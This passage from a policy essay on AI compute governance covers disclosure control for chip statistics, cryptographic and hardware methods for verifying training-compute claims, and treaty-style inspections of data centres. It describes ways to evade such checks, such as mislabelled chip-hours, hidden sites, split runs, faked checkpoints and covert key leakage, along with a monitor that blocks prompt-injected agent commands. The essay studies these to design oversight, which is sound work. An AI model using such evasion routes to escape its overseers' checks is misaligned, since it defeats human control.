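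Requests for information can undo this protection too. A journalist who asks for the combined holdings of companies with fewer than 800,000 chips would learn that they hold 800,000. Anyone with the published total of 1.7 million could then work out that the largest company has exactly 900,000. To avoid this, the regulator should use the same fixed categories in every release. The regulator should also check customs statistics, because a chip total that one office withholds might appear in another office's import figures. In European trade statistics, companies get special protection only if they ask for it, because the ordinary rules would hide too much of the data.

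**Wider bands** work well if they are wide enough. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would barely satisfy the p% rule, because the published 1.7 million could mean up to 1.75 million, which would raise the second company's upper estimate of the largest company's count to 1.05 million. But if the second company could tell from satellite images that the three small firms together have between 50,000 and 150,000 chips, it could place the largest between 800,000 and 1 million, within about 11 per cent of the truth. The band of 1 to 2 million would still protect the largest company.

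**Delay** leaves the figure exact but makes it less useful. If the largest company's holdings grew by half each year, it would have about 2 million chips by the time its rival read a two-year-old total. A rival that knew the growth rate could correct for this. Delay works better against securities traders, who gain nothing from shipment figures once the quarterly results are out.

**Added noise** works poorly with so few companies because the error needed to hide one of them is large compared with the total. If the second company knew that the small firms held about 100,000 chips between them, it could estimate the largest company's holdings to within 15 per cent whenever the random error was less than 135,000 chips. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 135,000, this would happen about two times in three. Reducing the chance to one in ten would take a standard deviation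 of about 1.07 million, or 63 per cent of the total, and about one published total in 18 would then be negative. In a market of 170 million chips where no company had more than 900,000, the same noise would typically change the total by less than 1 per cent.

For the five companies, a wide band is probably best for regular publication, with exact totals released after a delay if both large companies agree. Other statistics need the same care. If the regulator published the concentration index of 4,514 alongside the total, the second company could calculate an upper limit for the largest:

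√(0.4514 × 1,700,000² − 700,000²) ≈ 902,500

That is only 0.3 per cent too high. The regulator should also combine subsidiaries with the same owner before applying any test, because 12 data centre companies may have only two owners between them.

### What the public should be able to see

The European Union already collects figures on data centres' energy and water use but keeps those for individual sites secret. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, trace the secrecy to a clause that Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope proposed in early 2024, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. The Commission's earlier draft would have published only aggregated data, but the companies also wanted to prevent anyone from obtaining site figures through freedom-of-information requests. The public now sees only broad national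 figures.

The clause's breadth is hard to defend, though its origin does not make it wrong. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause may violate the Aarhus Convention, which guarantees public access to environmental information. In Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza klauzula w przepisach UE. Jaki jest prawdziwy wpływ bigtechów na klimat?*, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objects to the blanket presumption of secrecy and says officials should decide case by case what to protect. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes a legal challenge seeking disclosure.

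Energy planners need to know how much electricity data centres will use and where. In eight-chip servers, 1.7 million H100s would draw about 2,200 megawatts before cooling, but a grid operator cannot tell from that national figure which region needs a new power line. A town deciding whether to approve a data centre's expansion needs to know how much water the site uses now. Independent researchers need data to check what companies and governments claim, but Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam told journalists that very little is public.

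Companies have good reasons to keep hourly power readings and customer lists from competitors and spies. If they expect this information to be exposed, they may give the regulator inaccurate answers, which would make the published figures less reliable. But a site's total energy use for a year reveals much less. A rival that knew the site had 20,000 chips could use that total to estimate how busy they had been on average, but not when any particular run took place.

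The EU rule therefore protects some figures whose release would do little damage. Deciding case by case, as Irion suggests, would be slow if every operator could argue about every number. A regulator could instead decide in advance which fields to publish, with exceptions for military sites and others that can show a specific danger. It could safely publish most of the following:

- **The names of sites that have filed their reports.** Only 36 per cent of the relevant data centres in the EU report their data at all, according to Bug's *Američke tehnološke tvrtke lobiranjem izborile tajnost emisija podatkovnih centara u EU-u*. A list of names would reveal nothing about the companies' business, but it would let local residents notice a missing site.
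- **Expected electricity demand by region.** Planners need the amount and the place, not the owner. Where one company accounts for most of a region's planned growth, the regulator should combine that region with its neighbours.
- **Each site's energy and water use for the year.** The regulator could round the figures and publish them a year late.
- **An efficiency grade for each site.** The European Commission has proposed a common rating scheme, as reported by Wright (2026), in *European commission encourages more transparency for data centres*. A grade would help customers compare sites without showing how many chips each one has. It would not tell a town how much water its data centre uses, so it cannot replace the yearly figures.

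Researchers sometimes need more detail than a regulator should publish. Britain's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers analyse sensitive census records in secure settings, and its staff check the results before release. A compute regulator could do the same with monthly energy data, applying the p% rule to any totals the researchers wanted to publish. It should turn away applicants who work for a cloud company or an investor, because checking the results would not stop them from remembering the unpublished data they had seen.

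## Confirming a claim without seeing the data behind it

Suppose a company tells its regulator that it trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP last quarter. It could hand over its training records as evidence, but those would also reveal when its next model is due and how efficiently it trains. Several techniques let a regulator test parts of the claim while learning much less.

Both sides first have to agree on what the claim means. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold, such as training an existing model further, enlarging it or transferring abilities from a bigger model to a new one. For example, if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a model already trained with 9 × 10^25, the model's total exceeds the threshold even though neither training run does.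 The claim should therefore count all of each model's training, including earlier training by someone else.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of such claims into four parts. For this company, the regulator would have to confirm that:

- the declared jobs happened as described
- none of those jobs broke the limit
- the declared chips did no other large job
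- the company has no undeclared chips that could have done one

### Adding up the chips' time

Compute accounting checks whether a company's declared jobs add up to the capacity of its chips. If the company has 40,000 H100s, a 90-day quarter gives it 86.4 million chip-hours to account for. Its declaration might look like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger model | 35 million | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
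| Training the smaller model | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Answering users' requests | 28 million | None |
| Repairs and idle time | 9.4 million | None |
| Total | 86.4 million | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hours add up, but the company could have mislabelled some of them. Both training runs imply a utilisation of 40 per cent. If the company had spent the 28 million "answering" hours on the larger model at the same utilisation, that model would have reached 9 × 10^25 FLOP, still under the limit. At 45 per cent utilisation throughout, it would have slightly exceeded the limit. The regulator therefore needs to know what the chips were doing in those hours and how fast they could have trained a model.

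Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computing a customer did. The theoretical estimate applies the formula for training compute to billing records, so it depends on the speed and utilisation assumed. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed and the same utilisation, about 38,000 would be enough, so a regulator that relied on the higher figure would overlook some companies that could cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

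The empirical estimate uses hardware measurements such as operation counts, memory traffic and power use. H100s already have counters for many of these. Ansari considers the counters weak against someone determined to cheat, because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. An outside power meter may be harder to tamper with but is less informative, since power use does not rise in proportion to the work done.

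A company could also hide computing by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. If it said the smaller model needed 28 million chip-hours instead of 14 million, it could hide 14 million chip-hours of other work, but the model's apparent utilisation would fall to 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how fast each declared job should have run and treating unexplained slowness as a warning sign. Engineers sometimes write inefficient code, so slowness alone does not prove cheating.

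Software can help distinguish training a model from using it to answer users. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The tests mostly used jobs that the classifiers' developers ran themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise a job. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a provider would misclassify about 50 out of 1,000 honest jobs, too many to report each one to a regulator as a suspected violation.

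Accounting works best when someone other than the developer supplies the figures. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, whereas a developer with its own data centre reports both its capacity and the jobs that are supposed to match it. Accounting also reveals a lot, since the declaration above gives the size and efficiency of both training runs. The other techniques can check a declaration like this without showing it to an official.

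### Commitments and random checks

The company can commit to one version of its records before the regulator chooses which ones to examine. It records which job each chip was running in each hour, and adds a secret random number to each record so that nobody can guess the contents. It then turns each record into a short code and combines the codes in pairs, repeating until a single code remains. That code is a cryptographic commitment to all 86.4 million records. The company gives it to the regulator and keeps the records.

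The regulator now picks records at random. For each one, the company hands over the record and the 27 intermediate codes that connect it to the final code, so the regulator can detect any later change.

If a fraction f of the records is false and the regulator checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent. The same 300 checks work as well for 86 million records as for 100,000, because the chance depends on the fraction of records that are false, not the total number.

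In this example, 1 per cent of the records is 864,000 chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training at 40 per cent utilisation. Even if the company declared a run just under the limit and hid only the excess, 300 checks would probably expose the deception once the excess reached about 1 per cent of the limit. If each job had only one record, a single illegal run among 10,000 jobs would produce one false record, and 300 checks would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

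The formula assumes that the regulator draws records independently and with equal probability, and that the company cannot predict which ones will be drawn when it makes the commitment. It also assumes that the examiner recognises every false record. If the examiner recognises only half of them, the probability falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and the regulator needs about 600 checks to bring it back to 95.

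Recognising a false record is the difficult part, because a record marked "answering users" looks the same whether or not it is true. For training, an examiner with the data and code can repeat some of the work. They can start from a copy of the model that the developer saved during training, run the next segment and check whether the result roughly matches the following copy. The match may not be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake saved copies for training it never did, so examiners need further tests to catch this.

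If the company saves 10,000 copies of the larger model during training, rerunning the segment between one copy and the next takes 3,500 chip-hours. Rerunning 300 segments takes about a million chip-hours, which costs $5.9 million at the early 2024 price of $5.60 an hour. Saving 100,000 copies would cut this to $590,000, but the company would have to store 200,000 terabytes, since each copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

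Even a small random sample of records can also reveal a company's training schedule. An official who sees 300 random chip-hours from a 90-day quarter has one about every seven hours on average, enough to work out to within a day when each training run began and ended. Rerunning a segment of training requires access to the model itself. An auditor could check the records and rerun the segments at the company, then report only a pass or a fail, or the company and the regulator could use a protected computer for this work.

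### Letting a protected program read the records

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. It lets a program read the company's records without showing them to an official:

1. The company and the regulator agree on a short program that adds up the training compute for each model and answers only whether any model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Both read its code.
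2. The processor loads the program into the isolated area and calculates a short code from it, called a measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key installed by its manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The company and the regulator each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurement against the program they agreed on.
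5. The company sends its records in encrypted form, with a key that only the attested program can use.
6. The program checks that the records match the company's earlier commitment, then releases a signed "yes" or "no".

Several regulators can check the same attestation without trusting one another. Regulators should limit how many thresholds the program may test, so that repeated answers do not reveal each model's total.

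Baker and colleagues describe a pilot that tried a version of this with AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. Such evaluations can keep the developer's model secret from the testers and the testers' questions secret from the developer.

The regulator has to trust the processor's manufacturer, which could sign a false attestation or build a flawed chip. Hardware protection has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent. If a permanent flaw meant replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion. A regulator might accept some risk when enforcing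 a rule on domestic companies, since a company caught tampering with a chip would face prosecution. A rival state would have far more resources and less reason to fear prosecution.

An attestation proves which program ran, but not whether the records it used were true. If a company labelled a training record "answering users", even a perfectly secure processor would give a false answer. To prevent this, the AI chips could produce the records themselves. Baker and colleagues propose chips that run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for every job and stop the company from deleting any. Developers have built a limited version, but the full one would also need to detect training runs that the company had disguised.

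Scale is another problem. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, and Ansari reports that confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs. This may be out of date, since it relies on a source from April 2025, according to which Nvidia planned to include such support in its next generation of chips. Even if the new chips do support it, older chips would remain in use for years.

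### KNOX and the cost of keeping evidence

An experiment with AI agents suggests that chips could sign records with very little overhead. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where developers can test AI systems before selling them, but does not say how to build one. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a design that runs agents inside trusted execution environments on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100.

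For each request, a planning model lists the actions it expects the agent to take. A monitor compares every action with the list and blocks anything unexpected, such as a command that a malicious web page has given the agent. It adds each decision to a log, with a code calculated from the entries before it, so that nobody can delete or reorder an entry unnoticed. At the end, the hardware signs one attestation covering the whole log.

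Each hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds. With all its checks running, the monitor added no more than 0.42 per cent to the running time, and less than 0.1 per cent when only one agent was working. These figures exclude the slowdown from the trusted execution environment, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7 per cent, citing other researchers' benchmarks. If an AI chip could sign an hourly record in the same 4 milliseconds, signing would use about a millionth of its time.

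The monitor made no mistakes when it compared actions with the plan. Decisions about whether a disclosure was legal were less reliable, because KNOX leaves them to a language model. The model blocked every illegal disclosure by two of the three agents tested but only 82 per cent of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4 and 10 per cent of legal disclosures. A compute rule would mostly avoid this problem, since comparing a total with 10^26 takes no legal judgement.

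KNOX was not designed to check how a model was trained, and its tests used agents with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Its security doesn't cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, which a company has whenever the machine is in its own data centre. The regulator receives a log of what the agent did, but doesn't see the model's weights. A compute regulator should keep such a log inside the protected area and release only the answer.

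### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) proposes gathering evidence next to each AI chip. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the chip and everything outside it, and could read all the data and instructions passing in either direction. A sealed enclosure would hold both the chip and the processor, and would erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it.

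To test the company's claim, each guarantee processor would record how much computing its chip did and for which job. The processors would then combine their records over encrypted links and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP", without revealing the exact total. They could also sign a statement that no model above the limit had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. Such statements are much closer to the company's claim than an attestation about one program, because the evidence would come from the chips that did the work and the company could not edit it first.

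Everyone involved would have to trust the people who design, manufacture and install the devices. Under the proposal, anyone could inspect the published designs, and all parties could monitor the supply chain. Early versions may have to compromise on security, according to the proposal.

The same device could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that reached the limit. The proposal suggests that guarantee processors could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if it did not arrive. A government that controlled the updates could shut down a data centre by withholding them. Giving the owner sole control of the rules, or requiring several states to approve changes, could reduce this risk. But a regulator that only wants to check compute totals does not need the device to enforce rules, and leaving out that ability would make the device less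 dangerous and probably easier for companies to accept.

Such devices would not be ready soon. Ansari rates the design as still needing research and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that replacing enough old chips would take another four years. Even if the firms had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034.

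### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show a regulator that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The regulator can then rely on mathematics and the software that carries it out instead of trusting a chip manufacturer. The company first rewrites the calculation it wants to prove as a long series of additions and multiplications. It then produces a short proof that it knows secret numbers for which every step is correct. The regulator can check the proof in a fraction of a second without learning the numbers.

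For the company's claim, the secret numbers could be each model's total in the company's committed records, and the calculation would compare each total with 10^26. This takes very few steps, so a proof would be practical today. But the proof would only show that no total in the records exceeds the limit. To prove that the totals are right, the company would have to prove every operation of the training.

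Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a prototype for auditors that proves a particular answer came from a particular model. In their example, a bank shows that a credit score came from its approved model without revealing the model. The bank first commits to the model so that it can't substitute another one later. The prototype also shows how computationally demanding such proofs are.

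The smallest model tested had 110 parameters. It normally took about 5 millionths of a second to produce an answer, but proving the answer took roughly 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. The largest model, which recognises images, had 3.5 million parameters, and proving one answer took 7.8 seconds on a desktop-class Apple computer. Versions with as few as 415,000 parameters took just as long because the software padded all the calculations to the same length.

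Scaramuzza and colleagues count 1.8 billion multiply-and-add operations per answer for the image model, or about 3.6 × 10^9 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP involves more than 27 quadrillion times as much arithmetic. At the prototype's speed, a million such computers would need almost 7,000 years to prove the run. The comparison is crude, because training differs from answering and specialised hardware would be faster. But even with a thousandfold improvement, those computers would need almost seven years. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe an earlier system, ZKAudit, that can prove the training of small models.

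Auditors can reduce proving time by requesting proofs for a random sample of answers. When Scaramuzza and colleagues requested proofs for one in 1,000 answers from the smallest model, proving time fell to about 1.5 milliseconds per answer, averaged over all answers. The detection formula for random checks applies here too, so auditors may miss rare violations.

A company could also give a valid proof about the model it committed to but run a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the general problem to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. They suggest addressing it with an attestation of the model actually in use, which again requires trusting hardware.

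### Adding up several providers' records

Secure multi-party computation could expose a developer that splits its training across cloud providers, because it lets the providers calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. If one customer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP at provider A, 3 × 10^25 at provider B and 5 × 10^25 at provider C, the providers could calculate the total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

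In units of 10^25 FLOP, the figures are 4, 3 and 5. Each provider splits its figure into three numbers, called shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99 and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum equal its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others:

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
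| A's figure | 71 | 58 | 75 | 204 | 04 |
| B's figure | 22 | 90 | 91 | 203 | 03 |
| C's figure | 47 | 13 | 45 | 105 | 05 |
| Total | 140 | 161 | 211 | 512 | 12 |

Provider B receives 58 from A but learns nothing about A's figure, because A could have sent any number from 0 to 99 whatever that figure was. Each provider then adds up the shares it holds. If they published their three totals, anyone could add them to get 512, whose last two digits give the answer, 12 × 10^25 FLOP.

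Disclosing the providers' partial totals would reveal the customer's exact total, and any two providers could then subtract their own figures from it to find the third's. So the providers keep their partial totals secret and use them in a second calculation, which compares the hidden sum with 10^26 FLOP. They exchange more random-looking messages, and each sends the regulator a share of the result. The regulator combines the shares and learns only that the customer's total exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

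Adding three numbers by multi-party computation takes little computing power, but running an AI model the same way takes far more. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system based on this method that took 22 seconds to produce one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Multi-party computation is therefore much better suited to totalling billing records than to checking the models themselves.

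The calculation depends on the providers entering true figures. If provider C enters 2 instead of 5, the total comes to 9 and the regulator gets the answer "no". Providers could commit to their billing records beforehand and let an auditor check a random sample of those records against the figures they entered.

**Recognising the same customer.** The providers also have to know that they are adding up one customer's use. The developer might open accounts as a British subsidiary, an American parent and a research partnership, and the providers would see three small customers. The regulator could give each corporate group one number, based on its ultimate parent, and require every account above a certain size to use it. Know-your-customer checks would have to establish which group an account belongs to, and a developer that hid behind front companies could still avoid detection.

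The providers could hide which customer the regulator is interested in by running the calculation for every registered group and entering zero for groups they do not serve. No provider would learn which groups its rivals served. With 500 groups, they would do 500 sums each time.

The sum should cover a rolling year instead of a single quarter, because a developer could train for three months with one provider and then move the half-finished model to another. Heim and colleagues add that providers should look at a customer's rate of use as well as its total. A customer with 30,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months at 40 per cent utilisation, so a provider tracking the rate could flag it after a few weeks.

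A "yes" only gives the regulator a reason to ask questions, because the customer may have trained three separate models or spent much of the computing time answering users. The regulator would have to follow up with the developer and would probably need to see some records.

**Competition law.** Competition authorities worry when rivals share information about customers, because the rivals could use it to divide up the market or keep prices high. Secure computation prevents most of this sharing, but the answer itself still reveals something. If provider C were told the answer, it would know that its rivals had sold this customer more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP of computing, and could offer a discount to win the business. Only the regulator should therefore receive the answer. The providers would also need to agree on software, customer numbers and reporting periods, and would be wise to get a competition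 authority's written approval before meeting to do so.

Heim and colleagues expect compute oversight to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only providers and customers that handle very large jobs. But with so few companies in the market, a single answer about a customer can reveal a good deal to a rival.

### Comparing the techniques

Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now, but says attestation of training workloads, guarantee processors and proofs of training still need research. The table separates the simpler uses of each technique from the harder ones, and the costs it lists come from the examples and tests above.

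| Technique | Readiness | Cost | Who must be trusted | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Usable now with billing records; secure meters on chips need research | Low with existing records | Whoever counts the chips and labels the jobs | Hours and size of each job |
| Commitments with random checks | Commitments usable now; checking training by rerunning it needs research | $5.9 million for 300 reruns in the example | Whoever examines the records and reruns the training | Contents of the records it opens |
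| Trusted execution environment | Usable for a short program; covering a whole training run needs research | Under 7 per cent extra running time | Chip manufacturer, and whoever supplies the records | The agreed answer |
| KNOX | Prototype for AI agents | At most 0.42 per cent on top of the above | Chip manufacturer, and the model that judges legality | A log of the agent's actions |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal | New hardware for every chip | Designers, makers and whoever controls updates | The agreed answer |
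| Zero-knowledge proof | Practical for totals in committed records; far from frontier training | 7.8 seconds to prove one answer from a small model | The mathematics and software, and whoever supplies the records | That the statement is true |
| Secure multi-party computation | Practical for sums, not for large models | Low for sums | Providers, to enter true figures and not to collude | Whether the total exceeds the limit |

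A regulator could start now by combining the simpler uses. Cloud providers would commit to their billing records, a protected program would add them up, and an auditor would check a random sample against meter readings. This would make false records risky for a company that rents its chips. It would work less well for a company that owns its data centre and controls the meters, so the regulator would have to send inspectors there.

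None of these techniques alone can detect undeclared chips, because each starts from a list of chips, records or providers and can only test what is on it. If the company hid another 40,000 H100s in an unregistered building, its 86.4 million declared chip-hours would still add up. Random checks would find no false records, and a zero-knowledge proof about those records would be valid. A guarantee processor only covers the chip beside it, so chips that never had one would go unchecked. A secret data centre would not take part in a joint calculation.

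Baker and colleagues point out that a company that cheats will choose the route least likely to be detected. If the regulator has a 95 per cent chance of detecting an illegal run on declared chips but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the company will use the hidden site, and better cryptography will not make that site easier to find. The company could also split the illegal computation, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP on declared chips and 5 × 10^25 at the hidden site. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest lower thresholds for the separate checks, for example half the overall limit.

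Finding the hidden site takes outside evidence. Chip makers' sales records might show that the company bought 80,000 H100s, though it declared only 40,000, or an engineer who worked at the site might come forward.

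## Inspecting data centres when states distrust each other

When sales records suggest that a company has hidden chips, a domestic regulator can get a warrant and search its data centres, but a rival state will not accept a foreign warrant. If the United States and China agreed to limit the compute used to train AI models, each would want to inspect the other's data centres, and each would assume that some of the other side's inspectors were spies.

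States would have good reason to fear that inspectors might spy on them. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons and set up a network of cameras and radio relays to watch suspect sites. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden equipment in that network to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the UN agency's knowledge. A spy in a data centre could do more damage, because they could steal a model with a trillion parameters on a drive the size of a finger.

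Hosts also fear sabotage, since a device that inspectors attach to thousands of chips might disable the chips. An enemy could also use a list of declared sites to choose what to bomb. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They suggest deterrence and physical shielding as further protection. But each superpower also had submarines at sea in undeclared positions, so it could not lose all its weapons at once. A country that had declared all its large data centres would have no such reserve.

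Inspectors worry that the host will deceive them. The host owns the building, employs the staff and may control the companies that made the chips, so it can stage what they see. Rival states cannot rely much on promises of secrecy or honesty, because no court can force a state to return a stolen model or open a locked room.

### What chemical and nuclear inspectors may see

Two inspection systems have dealt with these fears for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an international organisation in The Hague inspects chemical plants and military sites. Under the convention's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs and must circulate it internally on a need-to-know basis. It must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to read that state's confidential information. Employees sign secrecy agreements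 that last until five years after they leave.

Any member can also demand a search, called a challenge inspection, of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host can protect secrets unrelated to compliance through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. The host's own staff take any photographs the inspectors ask for, and each side keeps a copy.

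The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar arrangement for nuclear sites. Under its model safeguards agreement of 1972, inspectors can study especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises, and the state need not send copies as long as the documents remain available. The agency must not pass what it learns to other states, but it may give specific information to its Board of Governors when the board needs it. The board consists of member states, so it may include a rival of the inspected state.

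These rules restrain honest officials better than dishonest ones. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the head of the chemical weapons organisation can discipline an employee who leaks and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But the organisation itself is not liable for the breach. Managed access is also less proven than its long history suggests, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

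Confidentiality also does not protect a site whose location everyone knows. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The attacks show why a government might hesitate to declare a site that its enemies have not found. They are not evidence of a leak, because the main sites had been public knowledge for years.

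Managed access would work well for counting chips in a data centre. The host could cover customers' names and switch off screens while inspectors chose racks at random and checked the chips' serial numbers. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the nuclear agency's practice of checking a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. But a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for users or training a forbidden one, so someone or something has to examine the host's most valuable records to find out which it is doing.

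### Letting a machine look instead

Inspecting nuclear warheads poses the same difficulty, because a measurement that proves an object is a warhead may also reveal its design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the secret measurement and displays only an agreed conclusion. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container, and a computer behind the barrier would test whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The inspectors would see a green or red light.

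The inspectors then have to decide whether to trust the device's light, since the host could have rigged it to show green. The inspectors could also have hidden a memory chip in the device. Both sides have to check it before the inspection, because the host will not let the inspectors take it home afterwards in case it has stored secrets.

One way is to build several copies and choose between them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspectors use one and take three others apart. If the host has rigged two, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and find nothing wrong with the other three is:

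(2 ÷ 10) × (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 13 per cent

No other number of rigged devices gives the host better odds, if taking a device apart always exposes the rigging. Even then, the inspectors would find a rigged device more than half the time. Britain and Norway later designed an information barrier together so that neither had to accept equipment it did not understand.

A warhead barrier can use simple, old-fashioned electronics that both sides can examine completely, but checking AI training requires running large models on modern chips, which have billions of transistors and are much harder to examine.

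### Declaring sites in stages

Before anyone can inspect a site, the host has to say where it is. Alexander Glaser, Sébastien Philippe and Edward Felten proposed a way to do this gradually in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), using North Korea's nuclear programme as their example. The state first makes a complete declaration of its sites and hands over a cryptographic commitment to it, then reveals the entries in stages as inspections and negotiations progress.

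Suppose a country commits to a list of 40 data centres and reveals ten at a time. If relations break down after the first stage, its rival has learned ten locations instead of 40. The country also can't change the other 30 entries to fit what the inspectors have found.

The commitment is most useful when inspectors discover a suspicious building on their own. The host then has to open the matching entry or admit that there isn't one, whereas without the commitment it could claim that the building was on the list all along and due to be revealed next year. The two sides would need to limit these challenges to perhaps five a year, because a rival that could ask about every warehouse in the country would soon have the full list.

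Inspectors who choose which entries to open can also test the list's accuracy. If three of the 40 entries understate the number of chips, inspectors who open ten at random have a 59 per cent chance of opening at least one of the three. Opening 20 raises the chance to 88 per cent.

This scheme suits data centres less well than nuclear sites, because companies keep building new data centres and moving chips between them. The host would have to commit to a new list every few months, and the length of each list would show how fast it was building. The host could hide its pace by always committing to, say, 200 entries and leaving the unused ones blank. Staging, however, only delays disclosure. A state that completes the process has given its rival every location, so it has to believe by then that the agreement is worth the risk.

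### Inside an inspected data centre

Suppose the host has now revealed a site with 40,000 chips, and the agreement forbids training any model with more than a certain amount of compute. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could check compliance without trusting each other's equipment.

| Equipment | Who supplies it | How the host prevents spying | How the inspectors prevent tampering |
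|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Host | No special measures needed | Compare their declared work with meter readings and repeated calculations |
| Power meters and network taps | Makers the inspectors trust, using a design both sides have approved | Watches their manufacture, scans them, takes a random sample apart and keeps them offline | Seal them in cases that show signs of opening, and examine a random sample |
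| Computer that analyses the records | Inspectors | Controls the surrounding room, the cables and everyone who leaves | Guard and operate the machine themselves |

The power meters estimate how hard the chips are working, and the network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips. A tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it cannot keep everything. Both countries would use identical devices that are as simple as possible and have published designs. Keeping the devices offline stops them from sending secrets back to the inspectors' country, and stops the inspectors from disabling them all with one command.

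Fitting one sensor to each chip would take 40,000 sensors at this site and millions worldwide. Fitting one to each eight-chip server would take 5,000 here, but the errors would be larger.

Anyone looking for hidden functions in a chip has to destroy it. Technicians strip away its layers (up to 100 in a modern chip), photograph each one with an electron microscope, and check that the circuits match the approved design. To save time, they can work on many copies at once, removing a different number of layers from each. This verifies only a sample of the chips, so the host must also make sure that nobody swaps the others before installation.

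The host country will not let its records leave its territory because they contain its models, training data and code. Baker and colleagues propose analysing them on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors bring the machines, lock them and operate them, so they know that the host has not tampered with the results. The host controls the room around the machines. It blocks any cable it has not approved, may line the walls with metal to stop radio signals, and searches people for storage devices on their way out. Its staff also watch the inspectors' screens to make sure they show only what both sides have agreed.

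An inspection could then go as follows:

1. The host loads its records of each declared job onto the guarded computer.
2. The inspectors' software picks segments of training at random, repeats them and compares the results with the host's.
3. The software estimates how much work the declared jobs required and compares this with the meter readings.
4. It tests whether any model broke the limit.
5. The host's staff check the answer before it leaves the room.

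The answer could be a single word, such as "compliant". This works like the information barrier, with a computer in place of the radiation detector. The drives would have to stay in the room afterwards or be destroyed in front of both sides, because they would still hold the host's models.

Smuggling out a two-terabyte model this way would take 16 billion years at one bit per answer and 1,000 answers a year. But software with a hidden purpose could leak an encryption key in 256 answers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the host check the content of what leaves as well as the amount. If the host knows which tests the inspectors will run, it can often work out the correct answers in advance and notice any that differ.

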